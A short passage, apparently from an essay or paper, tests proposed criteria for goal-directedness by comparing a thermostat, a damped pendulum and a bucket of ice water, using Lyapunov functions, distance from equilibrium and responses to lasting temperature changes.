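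None of the first four conditions admits the thermostat while excluding the damped pendulum. Requiring the Lyapunov function to fall wherever the state moves admits the pendulum and excludes the thermostat. The conditions that give the expected result, admitting only the thermostat, all use information that is not contained in the single flow being judged.

Distance from equilibrium depends on what supplies the energy, so the equations of a game don't define it. Testing a system against lasting changes means considering other flows as well. If the temperature outside drops from 5 °C to −5 °C, the heating runs for about two hours in each cycle and is off for 24 minutes, but the room still stays between 19 °C and 21 °C. Without heating, it would end up ten degrees colder than before. Below −9 °C outside, the heater can no longer warm the room to 21 °C and never switches off. But the bucket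 of ice water also passes this test, and hardly anyone would say it has a goal.
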